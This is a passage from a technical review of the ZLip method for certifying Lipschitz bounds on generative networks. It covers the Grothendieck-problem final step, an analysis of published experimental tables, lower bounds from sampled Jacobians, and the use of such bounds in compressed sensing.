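max ‖z‖_1 over all z in Z(c, E) = ‖[c | E]‖_(∞→1),

where [c | E] is the matrix E with the centre c added as an extra column. A point of the zonotope has the form c + Ey, with every entry of y between −1 and 1. The matrix norm is the largest ℓ1 norm of y0·c + Ey, where y0 also ranges from −1 to 1. Setting y0 = 1 gives exactly the points of the zonotope, so the matrix norm is at least the maximum over the zonotope.

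For the other direction, a convex function on a cube attains its maximum at a corner, so we can take y0 to be 1 or −1. If y0 is −1, flipping the signs of both y0 and y makes y0 equal to 1 without changing the ℓ1 norm. So some point of the zonotope attains the maximum, and the two quantities are equal.

Conversely, the ∞→1 norm of any matrix M is the largest ℓ1 norm on the zonotope Z(0, M). The two problems are therefore equally hard, and a method that approximates one within a given factor does the same for the other. Written with signs, and with c = 0, the task is to maximise

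Σ E_ij·s_i·y_j, where every s_i and every y_j is 1 or −1.

This is the Grothendieck problem, named after Alexander Grothendieck, whose inequality of 1953 limits the error of its standard relaxation.

For fixed row signs s, the best y_j is the sign of the jth entry of Eᵀs, and the sum becomes ‖Eᵀs‖_1. Trying all 2^k sign vectors s therefore solves the problem exactly, however many columns E has. Froese and colleagues credit Baburin and Pyatkin with this result for zonotopes in 2007 and extend it to a larger class of polytopes, which requires solving one linear programme per sign vector.

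If c = 0, then s and −s give the same value, so half the vectors are enough. For k = 20, that leaves 524,288 vectors. The final matrix of the smallest MNIST decoder has at most 784 + 600 = 1,384 columns, one for each pixel and each unstable unit. If consecutive sign vectors differ in one entry, each step changes Eᵀs by only one row of E, so the search takes fewer than a billion entry updates, or a few seconds. For the 50 latent coordinates in the medium decoder's layer list, there are about 5.6 × 10^14 vectors, and for a DCGAN's 100 there are far more.

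### A relaxation in linear time

Jordan and Dimakis replace each absolute value with a straight line. Suppose a coordinate z of the zonotope ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u. They represent |z| by a variable t and a binary variable a, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, with the upper limits

t ≤ −z + 2u·a and t ≤ z − 2l·(1 − a).

The relaxation lets a take any value from 0 to 1. For a given z, t can then be largest where the two limits meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

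t ≤ −z + 2u(z − l)/(u − l) = ((u + l)z − 2ul)/(u − l).

This is the straight line that equals |z| at both ends of the interval.

The paper's proof gives the limit as (−z + 2u(z − l))/(u − l), with −z inside the fraction. This line can fall below |z|. On the interval from −3 to 1, for example, it equals 0.75 at z = −3, where |z| is 3. Its highest value on that interval is 1.75, so a program that used it could report an upper bound of 1.75 when the true value is 3. The paper's separate derivation for the absolute value operator gives the correct line.

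A coordinate that never changes sign needs no relaxation, because |z| is then z or −z over its whole range. Adding the lines for all coordinates gives one linear function aᵀz + b, where a now holds the slopes. Its maximum over the zonotope is aᵀc + ‖Eᵀa‖_1 + b. Computing the ranges and computing Eᵀa each take one pass through E, so the running time is proportional to the number of entries in E.

### Why the relaxation gains nothing for generators

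The slope of the line, (u + l)/(u − l), is the midpoint of the coordinate's range divided by its half-width. It is zero when the range is symmetric about zero, as every range is for a generator. This conclusion follows from Jordan and Dimakis's formulas, but they do not state it.

The backward pass starts from the cube [−1, 1]^n, whose centre is zero. A transposed weight matrix adds no bias, so it maps a zero centre to zero. At an activation, an entry t with a symmetric range meets a slope between two limits, and the middle line of ZLip's band is t multiplied by the midpoint of those limits. That line passes through the origin, so the centre again stays at zero. The final set is therefore Z(0, E), with l = −u in every coordinate, and the line becomes

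((u − u)z + 2u²)/(2u) = u.

The relaxation replaces each |z| with its largest possible value. For coordinate i, that value is |E_i1| + |E_i2| + …, so the bound is the sum of |E_ij| over all entries of E. This is the largest ℓ1 norm on the smallest hyperbox around the zonotope, which one can compute without any relaxation.

Other lines would do no better. A line that is at least |z| at both −u and u has a value of at least u at zero, so the sum of such lines already reaches the hyperbox bound at the centre of the zonotope. (For the same reason, the misprinted formula is harmless here. It has the correct value at z = 0, so on a centred zonotope it can only make the bound too large.)

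In the worked network, the final matrix has the columns (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1, −1), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 6. We need to try only two sign vectors to find the exact norm. For s = (1, 1), Eᵀs is (2, 2, 0), and for s = (1, −1) it is (1, −1, 2). Both have ℓ1 norm 4, which is also the true Lipschitz constant over the box. The hexagon's excess area therefore doesn't raise the maximum norm, and all the error in the bound of 6 comes from the last step. The bound is still tighter than the 8 obtained by using boxes throughout.

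The last step also matters for the variant that pushes latent directions forward. Its starting cube is symmetric too, so the same argument applies. For the generator z ↦ (|z|, z), the largest ℓ1 norm over the forward set is 2, which is the exact constant. The entries of the set's matrix add up to 3, so a hyperbox at the end would give a bound of 3, no better than the backward bound.

### How much the last step can lose

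The second section used Khintchine's inequality to show that adding up row norms costs a linear generator at most a factor of √(2k). The same argument, with random row signs s and the columns of E in place of the pixels' rows, covers the final set of any generator:

Σ |E_ij| ≤ √(2k)·‖E‖_(∞→1).

The factor is about 6.3 for 20 latent coordinates and 14.1 for 100. It doesn't depend on the number of columns, so adding pixels or unstable units can't raise it. It compares the hyperbox bound with the exact norm of the same zonotope, and the true Lipschitz constant may be smaller than that norm.

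According to *Szarek and Ball made simple* (2026), Littlewood conjectured the constant 1/√2 in Khintchine's inequality while studying bilinear forms in 1930, and Szarek proved it in his master's thesis, published in 1976. In matrix form, the inequality bounds the sum of the columns' ℓ2 norms by √2 times the ∞→1 norm. *The optimal constants of the mixed (ℓ1, ℓ2)-Littlewood inequality* (2015) shows that √2 cannot be lowered, using a 2-by-2 case in which the ℓ2 norms add up to 2√2 and the ∞→1 norm is 2. The two-pixel generator (z1 + z2, z1 − z2) has the same values.

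For k > 2, the factor √(2k) is slightly loose. Xie (2026) notes in *Stability of Szarek's inequality with best constant* that Szarek's inequality holds with equality when two coefficients have the same size and the rest are zero. The argument's other step, from the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ1 norm, is tight only when all k entries have the same size, so both conditions can hold together only for k = 2.

Treating the two steps as one gives the exact worst case. For a column with a given ℓ1 norm, the average of |s_1E_1j + … + s_kE_kj| over all sign vectors s is convex in the entries and does not depend on their order or signs, so it is smallest when all entries have the same absolute value. For even k, the largest possible loss is therefore 2^k divided by the binomial coefficient "k choose k/2", which is 5.7 for k = 20 and 12.6 for k = 100. A matrix with one column for every pattern of signs attains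 this loss.

A trained generator is unlikely to produce that matrix. The last step would lose nothing if each column had only one nonzero entry, so that each pixel and each unstable unit responded to a single latent coordinate. For a 20-by-784 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, a rough estimate of the loss is a factor of 4. The loss is largest when many latent coordinates affect the same pixels, with signs that vary between pixels.

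### What a semidefinite final step could recover

The standard relaxation of the Grothendieck problem is a semidefinite programme. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as replacing each sign with a unit vector and each product of two signs with an inner product. A sign is a one-dimensional unit vector, so the relaxed maximum can't be smaller than the true one. The relaxed maximum also can't exceed the sum of |E_ij|, because inner products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1.

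Grothendieck's inequality limits the overshoot to a constant factor for matrices of every size. Jordan and Dimakis give this factor as 1.783, citing Braverman and colleagues, who proved that Krivine's earlier bound of 1.7822 was not the exact value. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) narrows the range for the smallest valid factor to between 1.7135 and 1.7818, so better analysis can improve the guarantee only slightly. A different algorithm probably can't improve it either. *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) explains that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a better factor than the Grothendieck constant if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

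When the hyperbox bound is as loose as it can be, the semidefinite bound must be smaller by a factor of at least 3.2 for k = 20 and at least 7 for k = 100. If the hyperbox bound is loose by a factor of less than 1.78, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the semidefinite bound is smaller, though it may be.

The weighted bound from the section on semidefinite programming also gives a certificate here. Give each of the q columns of E a positive weight w_j, and find numbers p_1 to p_k such that

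Σ_j (Eᵀs)_j²/w_j ≤ p_1s_1² + … + p_ks_k² for every vector s.

The ∞→1 norm is then at most the square root of (w_1 + … + w_q)·(p_1 + … + p_k). The best choice of w and p gives exactly the semidefinite bound, and any other valid choice gives a certified bound.

For the worked network, take the weights 3, 3 and 2. The sum becomes

(1.5s_1 + 0.5s_2)²/3 + (0.5s_1 + 1.5s_2)²/3 + (s_1 − s_2)²/2 = (4/3)(s_1² + s_2²),

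so p_1 and p_2 can both be 4/3. The bound is √(8 · 8/3), or about 4.62. Equal weights require only the largest eigenvalue of EEᵀ, which is 4 here, and give 4.90.

| Final step on the worked network | Bound | Largest possible loss for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbox, or the linear-time relaxation | 6 | √(2k) |
| Equal weights | 4.90 | √(kq) |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 4.62 | 1.7818 |
| All sign vectors | 4 | none |

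Jordan and Dimakis chose the linear-time relaxation because the semidefinite one "may be quite slow". The semidefinite programme's running time depends on the accuracy required. Its constraints are diagonal and fix the length of every vector at 1. Lee and Padmanabhan (2019), in *An Õ(m/ε^3.5)-Cost Algorithm for Semidefinite Programs with Diagonal Constraints*, solve such programmes to accuracy ε in time proportional to m/ε^3.5, apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of nonzero entries in the cost matrix. For a fixed accuracy, the time grows almost linearly with the size of E, as it does for the simpler relaxation. But the factor 1/ε^3.5 is about 3,000 for ε = 0.1 and 10 million for ε = 0.01.

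A certificate doesn't need a precise solution, however. After a solver finds approximate weights, one can raise the p_i until the condition holds. The condition involves a k-by-k matrix, and k is at most 100 for these generators, so checking it is fast even if E has tens of thousands of columns.

Random sampling can reduce the number of columns, but it isn't enough for a certificate. Froese and colleagues derive from earlier work that a zonotope with on the order of k·log k/ε² columns can approximate a k-dimensional zonotope to within a factor of 1 + ε. The algorithm finds this smaller zonotope only with high probability, so a bound computed from it could occasionally be too low.

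For a DCGAN, one can instead split the 100 latent coordinates into five blocks of 20, compute the exact norm for each block's rows by trying all sign vectors, and add the five results. The total is a valid bound by the triangle inequality. Applying the Khintchine argument to the five blocks instead of 100 single rows limits the loss to a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Even if every hidden unit of the CIFAR-10 DCGAN were unstable, E would have 31,744 columns and the search would take roughly 80 billion updates, which is feasible for a single latent box.

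### Where the linear-time relaxation helps

The symmetry disappears when the output-side vector u is fixed. A network with one output has u = 1, so its backward pass starts from a single point instead of a cube, and the final set is generally not centred at zero.

In the worked network, the first output alone corresponds to u = (1, 0). All three hidden units then receive the entry 1. The unstable unit turns its entry into 1/2 + e/2, with e between −1 and 1, and the final set contains the points

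(1.5 + 0.5e, 0.5 − 0.5e).

The hyperbox gives a bound of 3, as Fast-Lip did for this output. The linear-time relaxation gives the exact value of 2, because the two coordinates are never negative and always add up to 2.

It can also help when coordinates change sign. Both coordinates of the points (1 + 2e, 1 − 2e) range from −1 to 3, so the hyperbox bound is 6. The line for each coordinate is z/2 + 1.5. Since the coordinates add up to 2, the two lines add up to 4, which is the exact maximum.

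On a generator, the same benefit applies to any fixed weighted sum of pixels, such as the average brightness of a region. Jordan and Dimakis's toy classifiers also have a fixed u, because their scalar output is the difference between two class scores. But these classifiers have only two inputs, so trying all four sign vectors would give the exact norm of the final set with very little computation.

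## How tight and how fast were the bounds in experiments?

Jordan and Dimakis tested ZLip on six VAE decoders and two GAN generators, each in an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 version. They compared it only with Fast-Lip on these networks, which uses hyperboxes where ZLip uses zonotopes. Every latent region was an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05. VAE training pushes the encodings towards a standard normal distribution, so each region is only a tenth of a standard deviation wide in each coordinate.

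The largest decoder has five hidden layers, four of 200 units and one of 400. The convolutional decoder has a fully connected layer of 800 units followed by two transposed convolutions. Two more decoders have the same architectures as the medium and convolutional ones but use tanh instead of ReLU. The table gives the average bound on L^(∞,1) and ZLip's average time per region on an Intel i7-9700K desktop processor, without a GPU.

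| Generator | ZLip, MNIST | Fast-Lip, MNIST | ZLip time | ZLip, CIFAR-10 | Fast-Lip, CIFAR-10 | ZLip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest decoder | 681 | 6,300 | 0.83 s | 4,070 | 11,300 | 4.97 s |
| Medium decoder | 2,390 | 1.06 million | 1.22 s | 8,280 | 1.06 million | 5.99 s |
| Largest decoder | 6,560 | 57.1 million | 1.38 s | 8,390 | 17.4 million | 5.41 s |
| Convolutional decoder | 875 | 35,800 | 1.37 s | 5,970 | 61,600 | 10.3 s |
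| Medium decoder, tanh | 3,550 | 79,600 | 2.17 s | 2,260 | 297,000 | 3.90 s |
| Convolutional decoder, tanh | 2,400 | 77,100 | 2.95 s | 5,760 | 186,000 | 1.97 s |
| Fully connected GAN | 15.5 million | 295 million | 0.46 s | 12.4 million | 121 million | 1.14 s |
| DCGAN | 434,000 | 22.4 million | 3.46 s | 2.11 million | 46.3 million | 8.15 s |

ZLip's bound is lower in every row, and its advantage over Fast-Lip grows with the depth of the fully connected decoders. Jordan and Dimakis attribute this to the linear layers, where intervals lose precision and zonotopes do not. Both methods' bounds also rise with network size. Jordan and Dimakis think the bigger networks probably have both larger true constants and looser bounds.

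Fast-Lip took less than 0.013 seconds per region, except on the CIFAR-10 version of the fully connected GAN, where the reported 0.081 seconds may be a misprint. In the other cases, ZLip was 100 to 3,300 times slower. On the smallest decoder, certifying one box around each of the 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 2.3 hours with ZLip and about 17 seconds with Fast-Lip.

CIFAR-10 images have 3.9 times as many values as MNIST images, and bounds for the three fully connected ReLU decoders took 4 to 6 times as long to compute on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the method's backward pass, which starts with one column per output value. But network size alone doesn't explain the times. The fully connected GAN, with 1,792 hidden units, was the fastest on both datasets, and the convolutional tanh decoder was faster on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

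### Reading the published table

Another column in the paper lists the ratio of Fast-Lip's bound to ZLip's. For the largest MNIST decoder the listed ratio is 46,746, but dividing the two average bounds gives about 8,700. The column probably averages the ratios of the individual regions. Dividing one average by the other gives more weight to regions where ZLip's bound is large, so the result is lower if ZLip's advantage is smaller there. The two figures also differ for the medium MNIST decoder (1,024 against 444) and the fully connected MNIST GAN (53 against 19), but they are close for most of the other networks.

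For the largest CIFAR-10 decoder, the paper prints ZLip's value as 8.39 × 10 with the letter "e" in place of the exponent. The table above uses 8,390 because an exponent of 3 makes the ratio of the averages about 2,070, close to the 2,228 in the ratio column, while an exponent of 4 would make it 207. Fast-Lip's value for the medium decoder is 1.06 million on both datasets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

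The paper's text and layer lists give different latent dimensions. For the largest decoder, the lists give 100. Some online copies are missing that line, but the published PDF includes it. The DCGAN's layer list has no batch normalisation, so this network is simpler than the usual DCGAN.

### Are the bounds vacuous?

Two latent vectors in a box of radius 0.05 differ by at most 0.1 in ℓ∞, so the images they produce can differ in ℓ1 by at most 0.1 times the Lipschitz bound. For the smallest MNIST decoder, this limit is 68. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, any two MNIST images can differ by at most 784, so the limit excludes more than 90% of that range. For the largest decoder, the limit is 656, which excludes only 16%.

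The DCGAN ends in a tanh, so two outputs can differ by up to 2 per pixel, or 1,568 in total for MNIST. ZLip's limit is 43,400, so it is vacuous. The table below divides each limit by the largest possible difference, and any value of 1 or more is vacuous. The layer list for the fully connected GAN doesn't include a final activation, so its row is calculated with the wider range of a tanh.

| Generator | ZLip, MNIST | Fast-Lip, MNIST | ZLip, CIFAR-10 | Fast-Lip, CIFAR-10 |
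|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest decoder | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Medium decoder | 0.30 | 135 | 0.27 | 35 |
| Largest decoder | 0.84 | 7,300 | 0.27 | 570 |
| Convolutional decoder | 0.11 | 4.6 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| Medium decoder, tanh | 0.45 | 10 | 0.07 | 9.7 |
| Convolutional decoder, tanh | 0.31 | 9.8 | 0.19 | 6.1 |
| Fully connected GAN | 990 | 19,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| DCGAN | 28 | 1,400 | 34 | 750 |

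On average, ZLip gives an informative bound for all six decoders on both datasets, while Fast-Lip does so only for the smallest decoder. Neither method gives an informative bound for a GAN. The number of informative bounds is a more useful measure of ZLip's progress than the ratio between the two methods' bounds, because that ratio can be very large even when both bounds are vacuous.

MNIST allows a stricter test because most of its pixels are black. The average pixel value is about 0.13, so an average digit's pixels add up to roughly 100. Two such digits differ by at most about 200 in ℓ1, even if their strokes don't overlap. The limits for the smallest decoder (68) and the convolutional one (88) are well below 200. The medium decoder's limit is 239, so that bound alone can't rule out one digit turning into a completely different one inside the box.

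### Does the final activation count?

These comparisons require a bound on the pixels themselves, not on the values before the last activation. It is unclear whether the published bounds include that activation. Jordan and Dimakis's layer lists end the convolutional decoder with a sigmoid and the DCGAN with a tanh, but their pseudocode for ZLip starts the backward pass with a linear layer and has no step for a final activation. The lists for the fully connected networks end with a linear layer. But the VAE loss contains a binary cross-entropy term, which needs values between 0 and 1, so either the decoder or the loss must apply a sigmoid.

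The vacuity test holds whether or not the bounds include the final activation. A sigmoid shrinks every difference by at least a factor of 4 and a tanh never enlarges one, so a bound on the values before the activation is also valid for the pixels. If the smallest decoder's bound of 681 leaves out the sigmoid, dividing it by 4 gives about 170. The fully connected GAN's bound would still be uninformative after division by 4.

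A more serious concern is that the printed formula for the slopes of tanh and sigmoid misses the largest slope when a unit's range contains zero. If the experiments used that formula, the values for the two tanh decoders, and for any network certified with its final activation, could be too low to count as certified. The code is public in *LipMIP + ZLip* (revbucket, 2020), a GitHub repository with tutorials for both methods, so anyone can check this.

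### Why are the GAN bounds so large?

It is unclear from the experiments how much of the GAN bounds comes from looseness and how much from the GANs' true Lipschitz constants. GANs can learn larger Lipschitz constants than VAEs, as the experiments on two Gaussian clouds showed. Jordan and Dimakis trained their GANs for 25 epochs and report no measure of image quality, so it is also unclear whether these are good generators.

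Improving only ZLip's final step would not make its bound for the MNIST DCGAN informative. That step replaces the zonotope with a hyperbox, which for 100 latent coordinates loosens the bound by at most a factor of 12.6. Dividing the bound by that factor would still allow the images to differ by about 3,450, more than twice the possible maximum. For the smallest decoder, which has 20 coordinates, the factor is at most 5.7. The exact norm of its zonotope therefore averages between 120 and 681, and trying all the sign vectors would give the exact value.

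The product of the layers' spectral norms might give a tighter bound than ZLip on the GANs. With 100 latent coordinates and 784 pixels, converting a bound on L^(2,2) into one on L^(∞,1) multiplies it by 280. ZLip's bound of 434,000 for the DCGAN therefore corresponds to a product of about 1,550. The DCGAN has four linear layers, so the product bound would be smaller than ZLip's if the geometric mean of their spectral norms were below 6.3. For the fully connected GAN, the geometric mean would have to be below about 15.

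Trained layers could have such norms, but the paper reports neither the norms nor the product bound. The product bound would be informative on the MNIST DCGAN over the same box only if the four norms averaged less than about 2.7. Computing the norms takes little time.

### What each pass contributes

To find out where ZLip's improvement comes from, Jordan and Dimakis replaced the zonotopes with hyperboxes in one pass at a time for the three fully connected ReLU decoders trained on MNIST. The values below are average ratios to ZLip's bound, so 1 would mean that the replacement did not change the bound.

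| Decoder and radius | Boxes in the forward pass | Boxes in the backward pass | Boxes in both (Fast-Lip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 0.01 | 1.33 | 5.89 | 7.85 |
| Smallest, 0.1 | 3.08 | 3.11 | 9.39 |
| Medium, 0.01 | 12.7 | 43.8 | 276 |
| Medium, 0.1 | 51.8 | 12.3 | 411 |
| Largest, 0.01 | 123 | 85.7 | 4,239 |
| Largest, 0.1 | 1,358 | 26.6 | 26,018 |

The losses from the two passes roughly multiply, so using zonotopes in only one pass misses much of the possible improvement. For the smallest decoder at radius 0.01, the product of the two separate losses is 7.8, compared with Fast-Lip's combined loss of 7.85. For the larger decoders, the product overstates the combined loss by a factor of up to 2.5.

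In the backward pass, zonotopes help most on small boxes. This may be because nearly all units are stable there, so the zonotope passes through the network with little error, while intervals still lose precision at each linear layer. As the box grows, unstable units add errors to the zonotope too, and its advantage shrinks.

In the forward pass, by contrast, zonotopes matter more at radius 0.1 than at 0.01, and more in deeper decoders. A likely reason is that in a larger region, many units that zonotopes can still show to be stable look unstable under interval bounds.

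On a classifier with two inputs and eight hidden layers, however, Jordan and Dimakis found that the forward pass mattered most for small regions and the backward pass for large ones. They conjecture that in a large region neither kind of set can determine the state of most units, so the choice between them in the forward pass no longer matters. The two findings are compatible if the forward pass matters more as units begin to switch and less once most of them are unstable. For the decoders at radius 0.1, its importance may still be increasing.

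The paper's plots for the medium MNIST decoder and the smallest CIFAR-10 decoder show both methods' bounds rising with the radius. ZLip's running time rises too. Jordan and Dimakis write that the gap between the methods narrows as the radius grows, but their tables show no steady decline. For the medium MNIST decoder, the average ratio is 276 at radius 0.01, 1,024 at 0.05 and 411 at 0.1. The largest decoder's average ratio also peaks at 0.05. A few regions with extreme ratios could produce these peaks, so they may not be a real effect.

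### Small networks with nearly exact values

LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, provides a reference value on very small networks. The 2021 study used classifiers that decide whether a point in a square lies inside a circle. Each classifier has two inputs, hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and one output, the difference between two class scores. The next table shows average values over 64 regions for the network with six hidden layers.

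| Radius | LipMIP with zonotopes | LipMIP | ZLip | Fast-Lip | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 262 | 297 | 298 | 2,820 | 295 |
| 0.05 | 369 | 2,790 | 422 | 9,940 | 361 |
| 0.1 | 455 | 6,090 | 617 | 12,900 | 439 |
| 0.25 | 891 | 16,700 | 1,550 | 20,000 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 2,510 | 22,000 | 3,700 | 24,600 | 672 |
| 1.0 | 6,490 | 28,200 | 5,810 | 31,000 | 904 |

LipMIP normally starts from interval arithmetic. The version in the second column starts from ZLip's zonotopes, which made it up to 100 times faster on these networks. Both versions stop after 120 seconds and return the best upper bound found by then. Their averages are therefore upper bounds on the true average, and are exact only if every run finishes.

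At radii 0.01 and 0.05, ZLip's bound is about 14% above the better of the two LipMIP values, and at 0.1 it is 36% above. ZLip's average error is at least this large, and should be close to these figures where few runs timed out. At larger radii, the only estimate of the true constant is CLEVER's, which comes from sampling and can be too high or too low. ZLip's bound is 3.3 times CLEVER's estimate at radius 0.25 and 6.4 times at radius 1. At radius 0.01, CLEVER's average estimate is at least 13% too high, because LipMIP's upper bound on the true average is 262.

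In other tests at radius 0.1 that varied the number of hidden layers, ZLip gave the tightest certified bounds on the shallower networks. At nine hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than ZLip but was about a thousand times slower.

An error of 14% on these networks doesn't imply a similar error on a decoder. With a single output, the final relaxation can use the signs of the coordinates, and with two inputs, even a hyperbox loosens the bound by at most a factor of 2 in that step.

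### MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers

ZLip looks worse on image classifiers. Jordan and Dimakis bounded the difference between two class scores over boxes of radius 0.1 around test images. They describe ZLip's values as comparable to LipSDP's and much faster to compute. The values are comparable on the smallest networks, but ZLip's are far looser on the larger ones.

| ReLU classifier | Hidden layers | LipSDP | ZLip | LipSDP time | ZLip time |
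|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 of 20 | 2,940 | 5,590 | 18 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST | 3 of 100 | 15,200 | 93,400 | 263 s | 0.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 20 | 851 | 889 | 502 s | 0.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 100 | 7,230 | 63,200 | 2,880 s | 1.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 of 100 | 178,000 | 21.3 million | 4,810 s | 1.3 s |

On the MNIST network with six hidden layers, LipSDP failed with an error, while ZLip computed a bound of 17.7 million in 2.1 seconds. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, lowered all the bounds and in a few cases changed which method gave the tighter bound. For the smallest CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, ZLip's bound was 39.5 and LipSDP's was 192.

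LipSDP bounds an ℓ2 constant, and Jordan and Dimakis don't state in their description of the experiment whether they converted its values to the ℓ∞ input norm. The conversion multiplies them by 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. If the listed values are unconverted, LipSDP's bound for the MNIST classifier with three hidden layers becomes about 426,000, and ZLip's bound of 93,400 is tighter. For the CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers, LipSDP's bound is tighter with or without the conversion, which would raise it to 9.9 million, compared with 21.3 million for ZLip.

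These results probably have little bearing on decoders, because the regions are so different. The classifier's box, with radius 0.1 in 784 dimensions, has a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from centre to corner, while the decoder's box, with radius 0.05 in 20 dimensions, has a distance of only 0.22. Many more units are likely to be unstable in the classifier's box, in which case local information helps less and a global method such as LipSDP loses little by ignoring the region.

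A direct comparison on a decoder would be more useful. LipSDP would have to certify an ℓ2 bound below 5.4 to beat ZLip's bound on L^(∞,1) for the smallest MNIST decoder.

### Lower bounds from sampled Jacobians

Jordan and Dimakis report no lower bound for any of the generators, so the distance between their certified bounds and the true constants is unknown. The smallest decoder's true constant could be close to 681 or a small fraction of it. On the MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, CLEVER's estimate was 9.6, while the best certified bound was 15,200. The true constant could lie almost anywhere between them, since Jordan and Dimakis warn that CLEVER is unreliable for networks with many inputs.

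Sampling could narrow this uncertainty for a generator at little cost. For any latent vector x in the box and any step v whose entries are all 1 or −1, the ℓ1 norm of J(x)v is a lower bound on L^(∞,1). Choosing v at random would usually give a weak bound, but alternating between the two sides of the network improves it:

1. Compute J(x)v, and let u contain the signs of its entries.
2. Compute J(x)ᵀu by backpropagation, and replace v with the signs of its entries.
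3. Repeat until the norm stops rising.

No step lowers the value, but the process can stop at a local maximum. In the worked network at the point (0.6, 0.8), where the unstable unit is off, every entry of the Jacobian is 1. If v starts at (1, 0), which isn't a corner of the square, J(x)v is (1, 1), with norm 2. The signs of J(x)v give u = (1, 1), so J(x)ᵀu is (2, 2). Its signs give the new v = (1, 1), for which J(x)v has norm 4, the exact constant. For a decoder with 20 latent coordinates, one can also build the full Jacobian at a point and find its exact ∞→1 norm by trying every sign vector.

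Measurements of singular values can supply lower bounds as well. Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, studied the distribution of singular values of GAN generators' Jacobians. The largest singular value at any point of the box is a lower bound on L^(2,2), and so on L^(∞,1). If all the singular values σ_1 to σ_k at that point are known, Khintchine's inequality gives another bound:

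L^(∞,1) ≥ √((σ_1² + … + σ_k²)/2).

For 100 equal singular values, this is about 7 times the bound from one of them. Averages over the whole latent distribution are less useful. They give a lower bound only on the global constant, because a particular box can be flatter than average. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, gives no lower bound, because multiplying the whole Jacobian by a constant doesn't change it.

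Nazarov and colleagues improve on uniform sampling by taking more samples where they are likely to raise the maximum. Their algorithm scores each subregion by the largest Jacobian norm found there, plus a bonus that is larger when the norms vary widely and the samples are few. It draws the next point from the subregion with the highest score and occasionally splits the most promising one in half. On untrained ReLU networks with 64 units per layer, estimates from 50,000 samples were close to LipMIP's exact values. Within 60 seconds, LipMIP could handle three hidden layers, while the sampling method could handle eleven. The adaptive method may gain less on a decoder, because a box with 20 latent coordinates has far more subregions to explore.

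For a small enough generator, exact Lipschitz constants would show how tight the bounds are. According to *ExLipBaB* (2026), LipBaB, another exact method, handles any ℓp norm but, like LipMIP, accepts only ReLU networks. For a decoder that ends in a sigmoid, these methods could therefore compute the exact constant only for the layers before the sigmoid.

Until then, a high sampled value would be more informative than a low one. If the sampled average for the smallest MNIST decoder over the same regions were 300, ZLip's average bound would be at most 2.3 times the true average. If it were only 20, the bound might be very loose, or the samples might not have included the steepest places.

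## What can the bounds be used for, and how tight must they be?

How tight a bound must be depends on where the Lipschitz constant appears in the application's formula. In compressed sensing the constant appears inside a logarithm, so a bound 50 times larger may raise the result by only a fifth. In most other applications it multiplies a distance, so doubling the bound halves the latent region that a proof can cover.

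### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has values. The measurements are y = Ax* + η, where x* is an unknown image with n pixels, A is a known matrix with m < n rows and η is noise. Many images fit the same measurements, so reconstruction requires an assumption about x*. The classical assumption is that x* is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients in some basis are zero. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assume instead that x* lies near some output of a generator G. Their algorithm uses gradient descent to find a latent vector ẑ that makes ‖AG(ẑ) − y‖_2 small, and returns G(ẑ).

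Suppose that A has random Gaussian entries and that G has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L. Bora and colleagues prove that on the order of k·log(Lr/δ) measurements are enough, with high probability, to guarantee

‖G(ẑ) − x*‖_2 ≤ 6D + 3‖η‖_2 + 2e + 2δ.

Here D is the distance from x* to the nearest image that the network can produce from a latent vector of length at most r, e measures how far the search stops from the best fit, and δ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

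The Lipschitz constant L enters through a counting argument. About (4Lr/δ)^k latent vectors are enough to ensure that every point in the ball of radius r is within δ/L of one of them. Every image generated from the ball is then within δ of one of these vectors' images. A random matrix with m rows approximately preserves the distance between two given images, with a failure probability that falls exponentially with m. To preserve the distances between all pairs of these vectors' images at once, m has to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. This logarithm is about 2k·log(4Lr/δ).

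For the MNIST DCGAN, Jordan and Dimakis obtained average bounds of 434,000 with ZLip and 22.4 million with Fast-Lip. If r/δ is 1,000, the logarithm is 19.9 for the first bound and 23.8 for the second, so a bound 52 times larger raises the measurement count by about 20%. Alternatively, one can keep the same number of measurements and accept a δ 52 times larger.

These numbers illustrate the logarithm, but neither is a valid L for the theorem, because L must hold on the whole ball of radius r. The measured bounds hold only on boxes of radius 0.05, while a standard normal latent vector with 100 coordinates has length about 10. The theorem also uses L^(2,2), which can be up to 280 times smaller than L^(∞,1) for this generator. That would lower the logarithm by up to 5.6, more than the 3.9 difference between the two methods. The product of the layers' spectral norms suits the theorem better, because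 it bounds L^(2,2) over all latent vectors.

A tighter constant does little for small images. With 100 latent coordinates and ZLip's bound, k·log(Lr/δ) is about 1,990, more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and the theorem allows a further constant factor. For the smallest MNIST decoder, with 20 coordinates, the formula gives 269 measurements with ZLip's bound and 313 with Fast-Lip's. But one lemma in the proof uses m = 3k·log(4Lr/δ) measurements, which is 889 even with ZLip's bound, again more than the number of pixels. Larger images leave more room. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, and the lemma's formula gives about 6,600 measurements for k = 100 even if L is a million.

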